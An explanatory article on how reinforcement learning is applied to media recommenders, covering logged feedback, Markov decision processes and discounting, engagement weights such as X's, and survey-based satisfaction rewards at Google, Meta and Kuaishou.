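# Reinforcement learning from indirect and delayed feedback in media recommendation

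## How media recommenders work and how reinforcement learning describes them

A media recommender is software that chooses which videos, songs, podcasts or news stories a service shows each user. YouTube, Spotify, Facebook and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou all run one. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning about choosing a sequence of actions to maximize a total numerical reward over time. Recommendation seems to fit this description well, because the recommender shows something, the user reacts, and the recommender chooses again, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

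The problem is that recommenders get weak feedback. A chess program gets the result at the end of every game, whereas a podcast app might record only that a listener played an episode for eleven minutes. That is a hint about whether she liked the episode, but very little evidence about whether she will be glad two months later that she found the show. The app's records also cover only the episodes that earlier versions of its software showed her.

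### From the catalogue to the page

No large service can evaluate its whole catalogue each time someone opens the app. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) puts Kuaishou's load at more than 400,000 requests per second, each needing an answer in under half a second. Services therefore narrow the choice in stages, starting with methods that need little computation and using more demanding ones on the items that remain. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists the usual stages as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

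Candidate generation, or retrieval, cuts the catalogue down to roughly a few hundred items. YouTube's 2016 system picked hundreds of videos out of millions, according to the survey *Deep Learning to Address Candidate Generation and Cold Start Challenges* (2019). *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval model that YouTube runs over billions of videos. It is a language model with extra training on watch histories. Each video gets a short string of codes, called a semantic ID, and videos with similar content or similar audiences tend to get similar strings. The model takes in a user's history and generates the codes of videos they might click next, one code at a time, keeping several promising strings at each step. More than 95% of the strings it generates correspond to real videos.

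The number of candidates that retrieval models pass on varies considerably. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists generative retrieval models that pass on from 100 to 1,500 items. On Facebook, a lightweight model picks only roughly 10 to 100 of the available reels, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026.

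More computationally intensive models then rank the surviving candidates. They predict how the user would respond to each one, and the system combines these predictions into a single score. Meta lists ten such predictions for Reels, including how long the user will watch and whether she will like the reel, hide it or ask to see less like it. All ten concern the reel or the viewing session around it, and none concerns whether she will come back the next week. Meta presents the list as a selection, however, so other predictions may exist.

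Re-ranking adjusts the order to account for things that individual item scores miss, such as variety across the page or revenue. Some services, including one described in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), reorder the items a final time on the user's device. The result is a slate, the list or page of items that the user sees together.

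Kuaishou's OneRec is a newer design that tries to replace the funnel with a single generative model, which produces a set of videos directly from a user's history. By mid-2025 it was handling about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps. But OneRec still benefits from a separate selection stage. It generates 512 candidates per request, and Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that showing the model's own top picks only matched the old pipeline (time in the app rose by 0.01%), while letting a second model choose among the 512 raised time in the app by 0.54%. Most generative recommenders still work as the retrieval stage of a longer pipeline.

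In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, usually with some randomness, by which a recommender picks what to show in a given situation. What the user sees depends on the policy of the whole funnel, but any one team tends to control only part of it, which complicates reinforcement learning. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) describe how they brought reinforcement learning to YouTube. They trained one retrieval model on data from a mixture of recommenders, many of them outside their control.

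### What the log holds

After the user sees the slate, the service records what happened. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a data set from Kuaishou in which each record holds the user, the request, the time, the item's position on the display, the video and its author, the time watched, and flags for behaviour such as liking or forwarding. Fifty thousand users produced 1.3 billion records in 60 days, an average of more than 400 per user per day.

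Most of this is implicit feedback, behaviour that the service records as people use it, such as clicks, skips and watch time. Explicit feedback is what users say when asked or when they rate something. Researchers draw the line between the two differently. The Kuaishou researchers count likes and forwards as explicit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, also count purchases as explicit, whereas Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, treat a purchase as an implicit sign that the buyer liked the book. Users see a small fraction of any large catalogue and rate even less of it, so services train mostly on implicit feedback.

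Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a typical user journey at Spotify that illustrates the problem with such data. A user searches for "podcast" and finds a show among the personalised results. Later recommendations include the show again, and she is still listening after sixty days.

The feedback is indirect. Suppose the log records that Maya played the first episode for 25 minutes. She may have loved it, or she may have fallen asleep ten minutes in. Minutes played are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome we care about, which here is something like whether the show was worth her time.

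The feedback is also delayed. Whether Maya likes the show becomes clear only over weeks, as new episodes come out and she does or doesn't come back for them. By then the app has made many other recommendations, and several of them may deserve part of the credit. The app also can't rely on her early response alone. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they stick with.

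The log is also confounded. The app recommended the show to Maya because an earlier recommender predicted that she would like it, perhaps because she already followed two others in the same genre. Fans of a genre see more of its shows in the app, but they also play more of them regardless of what the app does, so a naive reading of the log attributes to the recommendation plays that are due to existing taste. Maya's taste for the genre is a confounder because it affects both what the app shows her and how she responds, creating a correlation that can look like a causal effect.

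The log also has no response from the user to shows that the app didn't put on her screen. Storing more data doesn't fix this. The ranker behind Taobao's shopping feed scores hundreds of candidates per request, and the system in *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) keeps up to 200 of the highest-scoring ones that users never saw. But it can keep only the ranker's guess about each of these items.

Ignoring that gap can make recommendations measurably worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a recommender in the now-standard way, rewarding it for suggesting the item each user chose next and penalizing its other suggestions. On a data set of office products, the share of test cases in which the user's next item appeared among the model's top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The other suggestions were plausible, often a similar user's next choice, and training had pushed them down the list for everyone.

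### A/B tests

The standard remedy for confounding is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of genre fans and casual listeners. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the difference between the versions.

Shani and colleagues ran an early experiment at the Israeli online bookstore Mitos. One recommender planned ahead, as reinforcement learning prescribes, and the other relied on predictions of what the shopper would buy next. The last bit of a random cart number determined which one each shopper got. Profit per session was 28% higher in the group with the planning system. To see how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, the researchers randomly reshuffled the profits among the shoppers 10,000 times, and 8%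 of the reshuffles did. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 5%, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The same team wanted to know how much profit the recommendations added. The site's owner refused to show recommendations to some shoppers and none to others, but agreed to switch the system off for a week. Profit per session was 17% lower that week than in the following week. Because the comparison was between two weeks rather than randomly assigned groups, a seasonal effect or special event could have produced some of the difference, as the researchers noted.

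Today's services have far more users and look for far smaller effects, such as the 0.54% that was a headline result for OneRec. But A/B tests have limits that more users can't remove. A test compares two whole systems, so it doesn't show which of several thousand recommendations helped. Testing what happens after 60 days also takes 60 days. No service can A/B test every possible way of matching millions of items to millions of people, so most of the learning has to come from logs, and A/B tests are used to check the finished system.

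### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning needs an exact statement of the problem, and the usual one is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps, which might be single recommendations or daily visits. An MDP has these parts:

- The state $s$ describes the user's situation: what she has played so far, the time of day, the device in her hand.
- The action $a$ is what the recommender shows, either one item or a whole slate.
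- The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that showing $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- The reward $R(s, a)$ is the single number that the system receives after a recommendation, for instance the minutes played.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ then gives the probability of showing $a$ to a user in state $s$.

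At Mitos the state was the last three books in the shopper's cart, the action was a book to recommend, and the reward was the net profit on whatever she added next. She could accept the recommendation, pick another book, or add nothing. An ordinary predictive model gives the chance that a shopper buys a book, but the MDP gives that chance both with and without the recommendation, because $P$ depends on the action $a$. The Shani system therefore favoured books whose sales a recommendation would raise over books that would have sold anyway. The order of purchases also matters. Buyers of Roger Zelazny's science fiction, which draws heavily on myth, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu mythology, but the reverse did not seem to happen. A system that accounts for later purchases can include the profit from those mythology books in the value of recommending a Zelazny novel.

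The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only the present reward counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count nearly as much as the present one. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a horizon of very roughly ten steps.

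Two value functions do most of the work. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the recommender follows policy $\pi$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from showing $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. Each follows from the other:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Together these make up the Bellman equation. Showing something now is worth today's reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the user ends up next. The equation accounts for the whole future without anyone having to list every path that Maya's next sixty days might take. It also suggests a way to find a good policy, called policy iteration, which computes the values of the current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest $Q$, and repeats until nothing changes. The Mitos system used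 this method. Maystre and colleagues describe their podcast work as one such improvement step, applied to one component of Spotify's recommender.

If $P$ and $R$ are known, all of this is calculation, under the name of dynamic programming. For the listeners of a podcast app nobody knows $P$. Reinforcement learning solves the same equation from samples, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains: it adjusts its estimates of value using observed cases of a state, an action, a reward and the state that came next. In recommendation those cases usually come from the logging policy, the one that was running when the service collected the data, while the question concerns a target policy that has yet to run. (Correcting for the mismatch involves importance weights, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the same action.)

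Researchers often choose $\gamma$ for technical reasons rather than from a considered view of how much next month matters. Shani and colleagues discounted "mostly for mathematical convenience", and Chen, Beutel and colleagues did it to reduce the noise in training. Maystre and colleagues cite two earlier systems, one for news and one for products, that used 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation per step. At 0.9, a reward a hundred recommendations later is multiplied by less than 0.00003, and the average user in the Kuaishou data sees well over a hundred recommendations a day. A system can therefore apply reinforcement learning correctly and still give almost no weight to tomorrow's rewards.

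### What the state leaves out

"Markov" means assuming that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. This is very nearly true for a chessboard, but it can't be true for Maya. She may be tired or sick of true crime, or her brother may be using her account. Any of these changes what she does next, and none of them is in the log. The partially observable MDP is a more accurate model. In it, the system gets only clues about a hidden state and keeps a running estimate of what that state might be.

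Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so in practice the user's history stands in for the hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes its summaries of past behaviour this way. These stand-ins have become much more detailed. Mitos used three books from the user's history and ignored age and gender. At YouTube, Chen, Beutel and colleagues represented their "belief" about the user as a list of numbers, which a neural network updated after each event. OneRec takes in the user's age and gender, her 20 latest interactions, 256 items she engaged with strongly, and a compressed version of a history that can run to 100,000 videos.

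A longer history should help, but even a history of a hundred thousand videos doesn't record the user's mood. Two listeners with identical records can be in different moods, and the recommender has to treat them alike. Worse, if an earlier recommender acted on information missing from the stored state, that information becomes a confounder in everything learned from that recommender's log.

### Bandits, and a choice between a clip and a series

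If $\gamma$ is 0, $Q(s,a)$ reduces to $R(s,a)$, transitions stop mattering, and the best policy is to show whatever gives the highest immediate reward. A learner that uses the situation to choose but counts only the reward of the present choice is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") among which a gambler has to choose. Bandits learn from experience and can personalise as finely as any other method, but they don't account for how today's recommendation affects how well tomorrow's will work. Ie and colleagues observed in 2019 that practical recommenders mostly predicted the immediate response, and in 2024 Maystre and colleagues still described the industry's algorithms as almost always trained on short-term measures.

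A system's label is not a reliable guide to whether it is a contextual bandit or accounts for later rewards. In the training recipe that Chen, Yang and colleagues study, the model generates 16 candidate items for a user and gets a reward if one of them is the item she chose next. The field calls this reinforcement learning, and the training algorithm does come from reinforcement learning, but in MDP terms the recipe is a contextual bandit because it doesn't count any later rewards.

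An invented example shows how much can hang on the difference. Each day that a user opens a video app, the app shows her either a clip or an episode of a series. The clip earns 10 minutes of viewing today and a 90% chance that she returns tomorrow. The series earns 8 minutes and a 95% chance. A user who does not return is lost for good and earns nothing more. Only one state matters, "still a user", so the Bellman equation for a policy of always showing the clip is

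$$V = 10 + 0.9\,\gamma V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9\,\gamma}.$$

Always showing the series is worth $8/(1 - 0.95\,\gamma)$ by the same reasoning. The better choice depends on $\gamma$:

| Discount factor | Always the clip (minutes) | Always the series (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.8 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| 0.99 | 91.7 | 134.5 |

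A bandit shows the clip every day, as does a reinforcement learner with $\gamma$ at 0.4 or 0.8. Showing the clip and showing the series are equally good when $\gamma$ is about 0.87, and above that the series is better by a growing margin. With no discounting, a user shown the clip makes 10 visits on average, for a total of 100 minutes, while a user shown the series makes 20 visits, for a total of 160 minutes.

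Policy iteration finds the same answer one step at a time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a user is worth 52.6 to an app that always shows the clip. Showing her the series once and then going back to clips is worth $8 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 52.6$, or about 53.0, which is slightly better, so the policy switches to the series. Always showing the series is worth 55.2, and switching to the clip for a single day would lower that to 54.7, so policy iteration stops.

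One day's choice changes the total by only about half a minute out of 55. The ranking also depends on return rates that a real service would have to estimate. If the true rate for the series were 94% instead of 95%, its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ would drop to 51.9 and the clip would rank higher. An A/B test would need around 8,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and the result would cover only one series and one kind of user.

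The calculation doesn't account for why people return. Viewers may look forward to one series all day because it is better, and return to another each evening because every episode ends on a cliffhanger, a habit they would rather break. If both series earn 8 minutes and a 95% chance of return, both are worth 55.2. A higher discount factor gives future rewards more weight, but it doesn't change what the reward measures. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. Chen, Beutel and colleagues write of maximising users' "long term satisfaction", and the signals they name for it are clicks and watch time.

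### From a bookstore to YouTube

The idea existed long before large services used it. Mitos, the shop studied in the 2005 paper, sold just over 15,000 items, which Shani and colleagues cut to 116 for their offline test of purchase prediction. They judged standard reinforcement learning unsuitable for a shop because it starts by behaving at random and improves slowly, so they estimated the MDP from past sales and updated it every two or three weeks. The planning itself may have contributed little. When they simulated shoppers with the learned model, the best long-run policy was worth 118.5 shekels per user, compared with 117.0 for simply recommending the most likely purchase. This small difference is a reason to treat the 28% from the live test with caution.

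Little work followed for more than a decade. Lin and colleagues found only a few papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation between 2005 and 2017 and a rise from 2018 on, which they credit to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Scale is largely the reason. Mitos stored its policy as a table with a row for each sequence of books, about 25,000 rows in the main parts of the model, but a table like that cannot cover millions of videos and a billion histories. A neural network can apply what it learns about one user or video to similar ones. Facebook researchers described uses of reinforcement learning in 2018, and the two YouTube systems followed within about a year. Neither YouTube team had to start by showing people random videos, which avoided the objection that had stopped the bookstore. Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained their policy on logs from the recommenders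 already in service, and Ie and colleagues built theirs on top of an existing short-term system. As late as 2025, however, Kuaishou's engineers wrote that reinforcement learning had shown limited impact in traditional, multi-stage recommenders.

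## Building a reward from clicks, watch time and survey answers

The discount factor sets how much future rewards count, but the service still has to define the reward. After Maya sees a video, the service might record that she watched 40 seconds, liked it and didn't share it. A reinforcement learner needs a single number as its reward, so the service has to put seconds, likes and shares on one scale.

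The usual way is a weighted sum. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the user takes action $k$ (a like, say) and 0 if she doesn't. For watch time, $y_k$ is the number of seconds. The company picks a weight $w_k$ for each action, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, y_k.$$

Before the service shows the video, it doesn't know what Maya will do. But its ranking models predict $p_k(s,a)$, the probability of each action or the expected number of seconds, and these give the expected reward:

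$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(s,a).$$

A typical ranker computes this expected reward for every candidate and sorts by it, which makes it a contextual bandit. A reinforcement learner would record $r$ after Maya reacts and add later rewards to it. In both cases the weights determine what the system optimizes, and no data set contains the correct weights.

### A worked sum with X's weights

Companies rarely publish their weights, and Meta gives none for its Reels predictions. X, formerly Twitter, is the main exception. xAI's *X algorithm*, the public code for X's main feed, describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. When X released a version of this code in January 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun called it "redacted", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Antipov (2026) reported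 in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights on 13 August.

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights. The table applies four of them, with invented probabilities, to two invented posts that X might show Maya: a rant about a football referee and a diagram that explains the offside rule.

| Action | Weight | Rant: chance | Rant: points | Diagram: chance | Diagram: points |
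|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 0.8% | 0.040 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.4% | −0.173 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | 0.087 |

The rant ranks first because Maya is five times as likely to reply to it. But X has since raised the penalty for "not interested" several times. Mick, who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight was −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in early December 2026. If we put −55.72 in the table and keep the posts and the predictions about Maya the same, the rant's score drops to 0.047 and the diagram's to 0.074, so the diagram ranks first. The order changes once the penalty passes about 46.7, which X's did in September.

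The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer and also compensate for how rare each action is. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, even though its weight is 468 times as large (234 divided by 0.5). If the model gives Maya a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts only 0.0023 points, less than half of what a 1% chance of a like adds. A large weight can mean that X cares about an action or that the action almost never happens, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

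A platform may also adjust the scores after summing. X, for example, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the batch.

X's choices have changed a lot over the years. Twitter first published its formula in 2023, and *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that a reply then counted as much as 27 retweets. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as five retweets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long people lingered on a post. He thought this was good, because rewarding lingering would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 formula adds 0.004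 points for each second it predicts someone will linger, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty did in August.

### Same viewing, different satisfaction

Narayanan's worry applies to any reward based only on behaviour. A policy rewarded for watch time will learn to increase it, whatever viewers later think of the time they spent. One remedy is to ask viewers what they thought of what they watched.

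In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Google studied more than two million interactions on a large, unnamed commercial platform. Users had rated how satisfying they found each item on a scale from one to five. The researchers compared these ratings with the completion ratio, which is the time a user spent on an item divided by the item's length. People tended to finish more of the items they rated highly. But completion ratios varied widely at each rating, and interactions with the same completion ratio had very different levels of satisfaction.

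Survey answers are scarce. The platform asks users about an item from their recent history, and about 2% of these surveys get a response. Only about one in thousands of engagement records has a rating, so if the team simply added ratings to the reward wherever they existed, nearly all the rewards would stay the same.

The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the missing answers, which statisticians call imputation. It works roughly like this:

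1. The main network, the one that chooses items, turns Maya's history and the current context into a list of numbers representing her state. It has a similar list for each item.
2. A small additional network takes both lists and predicts the probability that Maya would rate the item four or five. Earlier user studies had found that people who give those ratings are satisfied.
3. The survey answers train only the additional network. The team blocks them from changing the shared lists, which the main network learns from far more plentiful data.
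4. The predicted probability goes into the reward for every item that Maya consumed, whether or not she ever saw a survey about it.

Most people who answer give high ratings, so a network could do well by always predicting a high rating. To prevent this, the team counted each low rating three or five times as heavily in training, then adjusted the predictions to reflect the true proportions of high and low ratings. They also trained the policy on engagement alone until the satisfaction network was reasonably accurate.

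The reward is then engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction, with a cut-off. If $e$ is the engagement reward and $\hat{p}$ the predicted probability that the user is satisfied,

$$r = \begin{cases} e \times \hat{p} & \text{if } \hat{p} > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose engagement is measured only in minutes. A 12-minute view with $\hat{p} = 0.80$ gets a reward of 9.6. A 20-minute view with $\hat{p} = 0.74$ would get 14.8 without the cut-off, but gets zero with it. In live tests, multiplying without a cut-off reduced the time people spent on unsatisfying items but didn't significantly increase the time they spent on satisfying ones. With the cut-off, both measures improved.

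The REINFORCE method uses this reward to train a policy, making each choice more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The predicted survey answers feed into that return, which, unlike X's ranking formula, includes later rewards.

### What happened in the live test

Christakopoulou and colleagues ran A/B tests for over a month. In both groups, a REINFORCE retrieval model was one of several models that nominated candidates for a separate ranker. Only the experimental group's REINFORCE model included satisfaction in its reward.

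| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

These are small changes, but the team altered only one of the models that nominate candidates, and the ranker could still overrule it.

The two engagement rows are partly based on predictions, so they need careful interpretation. Real survey answers were too rare for the main comparison, so the researchers used another model to estimate how satisfied users were with everything they consumed. This model has different inputs and a different design from the one in the reward, but both predict survey responses and may make some of the same mistakes. Predicting "satisfied or not" worked better live than predicting the exact rating, and the researchers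 suspect this may be because the measuring model was trained in a similar way. If so, part of the measured improvement came from the similarity between the two models.

The remaining rows are more reassuring. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are actions people took, and the satisfaction network never saw them in training. The raw survey answers also moved in the right direction, although the paper gives no significance test for them. The same team's 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, had already described this design and included live experiments.

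In offline tests, the network predicted survey answers equally well from the user's state alone and from the item, its creator and the time spent on it combined. So the answers depend about as much on the user and her situation as on what she watched. Habit presumably explains some of this, since some people give five stars to everything and others almost never do. If people with histories like Maya's rate harshly, her predicted answers will rarely pass the 0.75 cut-off, most of her viewing will earn no reward, and the policy will learn mainly from people who are easier to please.

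### Survey scores in Meta's and Kuaishou's rankers

A survey can also influence recommendations without reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from one to five. It weights the responses to correct for who got the question and who answered it, then converts them to yes or no.

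The model is a thin layer on top of the existing ranker. It takes the ranker's predictions of likes, watch time and so on, along with some facts about the user and the video, and outputs the probability of a yes. A few thousand answers a day are enough for a small model to learn which combinations of these predictions go with a good match, but too few to train a large model from scratch.

Meta compared the layer with its previous rule of thumb for guessing interests from behaviour. Precision, the share of flagged videos that users agreed matched their interests, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so the new layer is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it flags. Recall, the share of true matches that the system flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

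In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. The 5.2% increase is much larger than OneRec's 0.54%, but the two may not be comparable because Meta doesn't define total engagement or say how long the tests ran in its announcement.

In the last stage of ranking, the predicted answer is one more input to the weighted formula, where a high score gives a video what Meta calls a modest boost and a low score demotes it. Meta also uses the prediction in retrieval to find candidates. It isn't a reinforcement learning reward here, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the system adds up predicted answers over Maya's future visits. The formula doesn't optimize for retention, though retention might improve anyway if people come back more when they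 see things they care about.

Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options yes, no and uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the app attaches this question to about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those get a response. A million views therefore yield fewer than 100 answers.

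The Kuaishou team worried that so few survey answers would have little effect alongside the behavioural data. They gave the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranker and trained that part to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they didn't. An extra training loss term pulls the main ranker's order towards the survey part's order. The app uses only the main ranker's score to pick videos. In offline tests built from survey answers, this design put a satisfying video first in 47.7% of cases in one part of the app and 51.1% in another. An imputation network that the team built for comparison did so in 44.6% and 44.9%.

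In a seven-day A/B test, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53% in the two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Engagement and survey ratings also rose together at Meta. These tests therefore provide little evidence about changes that would make people more satisfied but also make them watch less. In such cases, what a service does depends on how much weight its reward gives to satisfaction and to watch time.

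### Learning the reward from whole histories

All of these methods attach a score to a single item. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that it's hard to tell how much one video contributed to someone's coming back more often, but easy to tell which of two histories went better. If Maya opens the app a little more each week in one history and gradually stops using it in another, a judge can pick the better history without knowing which video made the difference.

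The researchers use such comparisons to train a reward model $\hat{r}(s,a)$, which gives each recommendation a score. It assumes that the probability of preferring history 1 to history 0 depends on the total scores:

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}$$

If the scores in history 1 add up to 3 and those in history 0 add up to 2, the model predicts that the judge will prefer history 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judgements. Language model developers use the same formula to learn from people's choices between two answers.

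A single comparison gives information about the totals but not about how to divide them among the recommendations. The model can divide them only by generalising over many pairs, giving a higher score to any kind of video that appears often in the better histories. It does so even when those videos appear there for another reason, such as a holiday during which everyone watched more.

The team took the histories of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform over several months and made 20,000 pairs of segments, each 100 recommendation requests long. A script compared the segments in each pair, although the paper's full title refers to human preferences. It added up points for sessions that were longer than the user's average and for returns that were quicker than average. The model therefore learned to spread a measure of engagement over individual recommendations. This is useful because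 engagement over weeks is hard to learn from directly, but it doesn't bring the reward any closer to what users would say they want. People could judge the pairs instead, though it's not obvious that a stranger could tell from two activity logs whether a user was happy or just hooked.

PrefRec scored 21% higher than the best competing method on session length, 55% higher on visit frequency and 30% higher on a mixture of both. These scores are estimates from old logs, with no live test. The competing methods also had no explicit reward to learn from, which makes PrefRec's lead less impressive.

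### What a one-question survey measures

The three companies ask similar survey questions, but they measure different things. Kuaishou asks about satisfaction with the video on screen, and Li and colleagues want the question to capture the immediate experience. Google asks about an item from the user's recent history. Meta asks how well a video matches the user's interests, and a keen cyclist could truthfully say that a video of a bicycle crash matches hers very well and still wish she hadn't seen it.

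None of the questions covers more than one item. Imagine that Maya watches 60 short videos in bed and would honestly call 50 of them satisfying. She might also say that she wishes she had stopped after ten. A survey about single videos can't pick this up however many people answer it, and a reward built from the answers would treat the evening as a success. (Whether people who spend more time on such services are actually worse off is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

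Li and colleagues checked their survey's validity by comparing answers with behaviour. People who answered "satisfied" watched and interacted with the video more than they usually did, and people who answered "dissatisfied" did so less, so the answers aren't random taps. But agreement with behaviour is a strange test for a survey that is needed because behaviour is an unreliable guide. The cases where the two disagree are the informative ones, and an average over all cases hides them.

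Who chooses to answer can also skew survey results. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people respond more readily about things they loved, which would explain why high ratings dominate. Meta's weighting can correct for this only as far as its records distinguish people who answer from those who don't, a general problem with nonresponse. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it gets no answers about videos that people swiped away at once. That's sensible if the aim is a considered opinion, but the predictor must then extrapolate to the videos that users found least tolerable.

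### When the system optimises a prediction

A recommender that chooses the videos with the highest predicted survey scores will find good videos, but also ones that the model overrates.

Suppose there are 100 candidate videos, and their true chances of satisfying Maya average 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The model's errors also have a standard deviation of 8 points and are independent of the true chances, and both follow bell curves. The video with the highest prediction will, on average, have a predicted chance of 88% and a true chance of 74%. With 1,000 candidates, the predicted chance rises to 97% and the true chance to 78%. Adding candidates therefore helps Maya, but it also widens the gap between the predicted and true chances from 14 points to 18.

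Good calibration would remove this gap. A calibrated model's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, so a model as noisy as the one in the example would have to make more cautious predictions. But the engineers can check calibration only on videos that people saw and rated. An earlier policy chose most of those videos, and a new policy picks different ones. When Xue and colleagues trained their policy in the ordinary way, it did poorly. They think this may be because it chose actions very different from those in the data, where the reward model couldn't predict well. They then estimated future value only from actions that the data contained.

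They also found that the policy did worse when they skipped the reward model's initial training or stopped updating the model afterwards. They attributed the benefit of updating to shifts in people's preferences. But the comparisons in their experiment came from a fixed collection, so the reward model may simply have needed more training.

Collecting fresh survey answers from a live service is probably the best protection. If the model overrates videos with soothing music, the policy will show more of them, some viewers will rate them poorly, and the next round of training will lower the predictions. Christakopoulou and colleagues kept training their model during the test, using interactions less than a day old. The correction is slow when only 2% of surveys get a response. In the meantime, the 0.75 cut-off makes mistakes more harmful, since raising a prediction from 0.74 to 0.76 raises the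 reward from zero to three quarters of the full engagement reward.

People who make videos and posts also respond to the scores. X gives points for predicted replies, which encourages people to write posts that beg for them. Mick reports that X now labels such posts, and according to the code's description of the label, predicted replies "are not counted" when X ranks them. One of the switches involved isn't in the public code, so the rule may not be active yet. A better prediction model wouldn't have solved this problem, because it could predict replies perfectly even though a reply no longer means what it did when X chose the weight.

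The same could happen to survey answers, and collecting new ones wouldn't fix it, because people would be answering the same question. Survey ratings improved in all three live tests, which is good evidence that the systems weren't merely exploiting errors in their predictors. It's weaker evidence that users were better off, since each company judged its system mainly by the survey question it had trained on and by more engagement data. Asking people the next morning whether they were glad they had watched would be a stricter check, but none of the three teams reports doing this.

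## Whether engagement rewards serve users' wellbeing

A media service could build its reward around any of four things:

- Engagement is what Maya does in the app, such as the minutes she watches and the replies she writes.
- Satisfaction with an item is what she says about a video just after seeing it.
- Approval on reflection is what she says later, perhaps the next morning, about the whole evening or about how she would like to use the app.
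- Wellbeing over months is how her life is going, including her mood and sleep, whether or not she connects any of it with the app.

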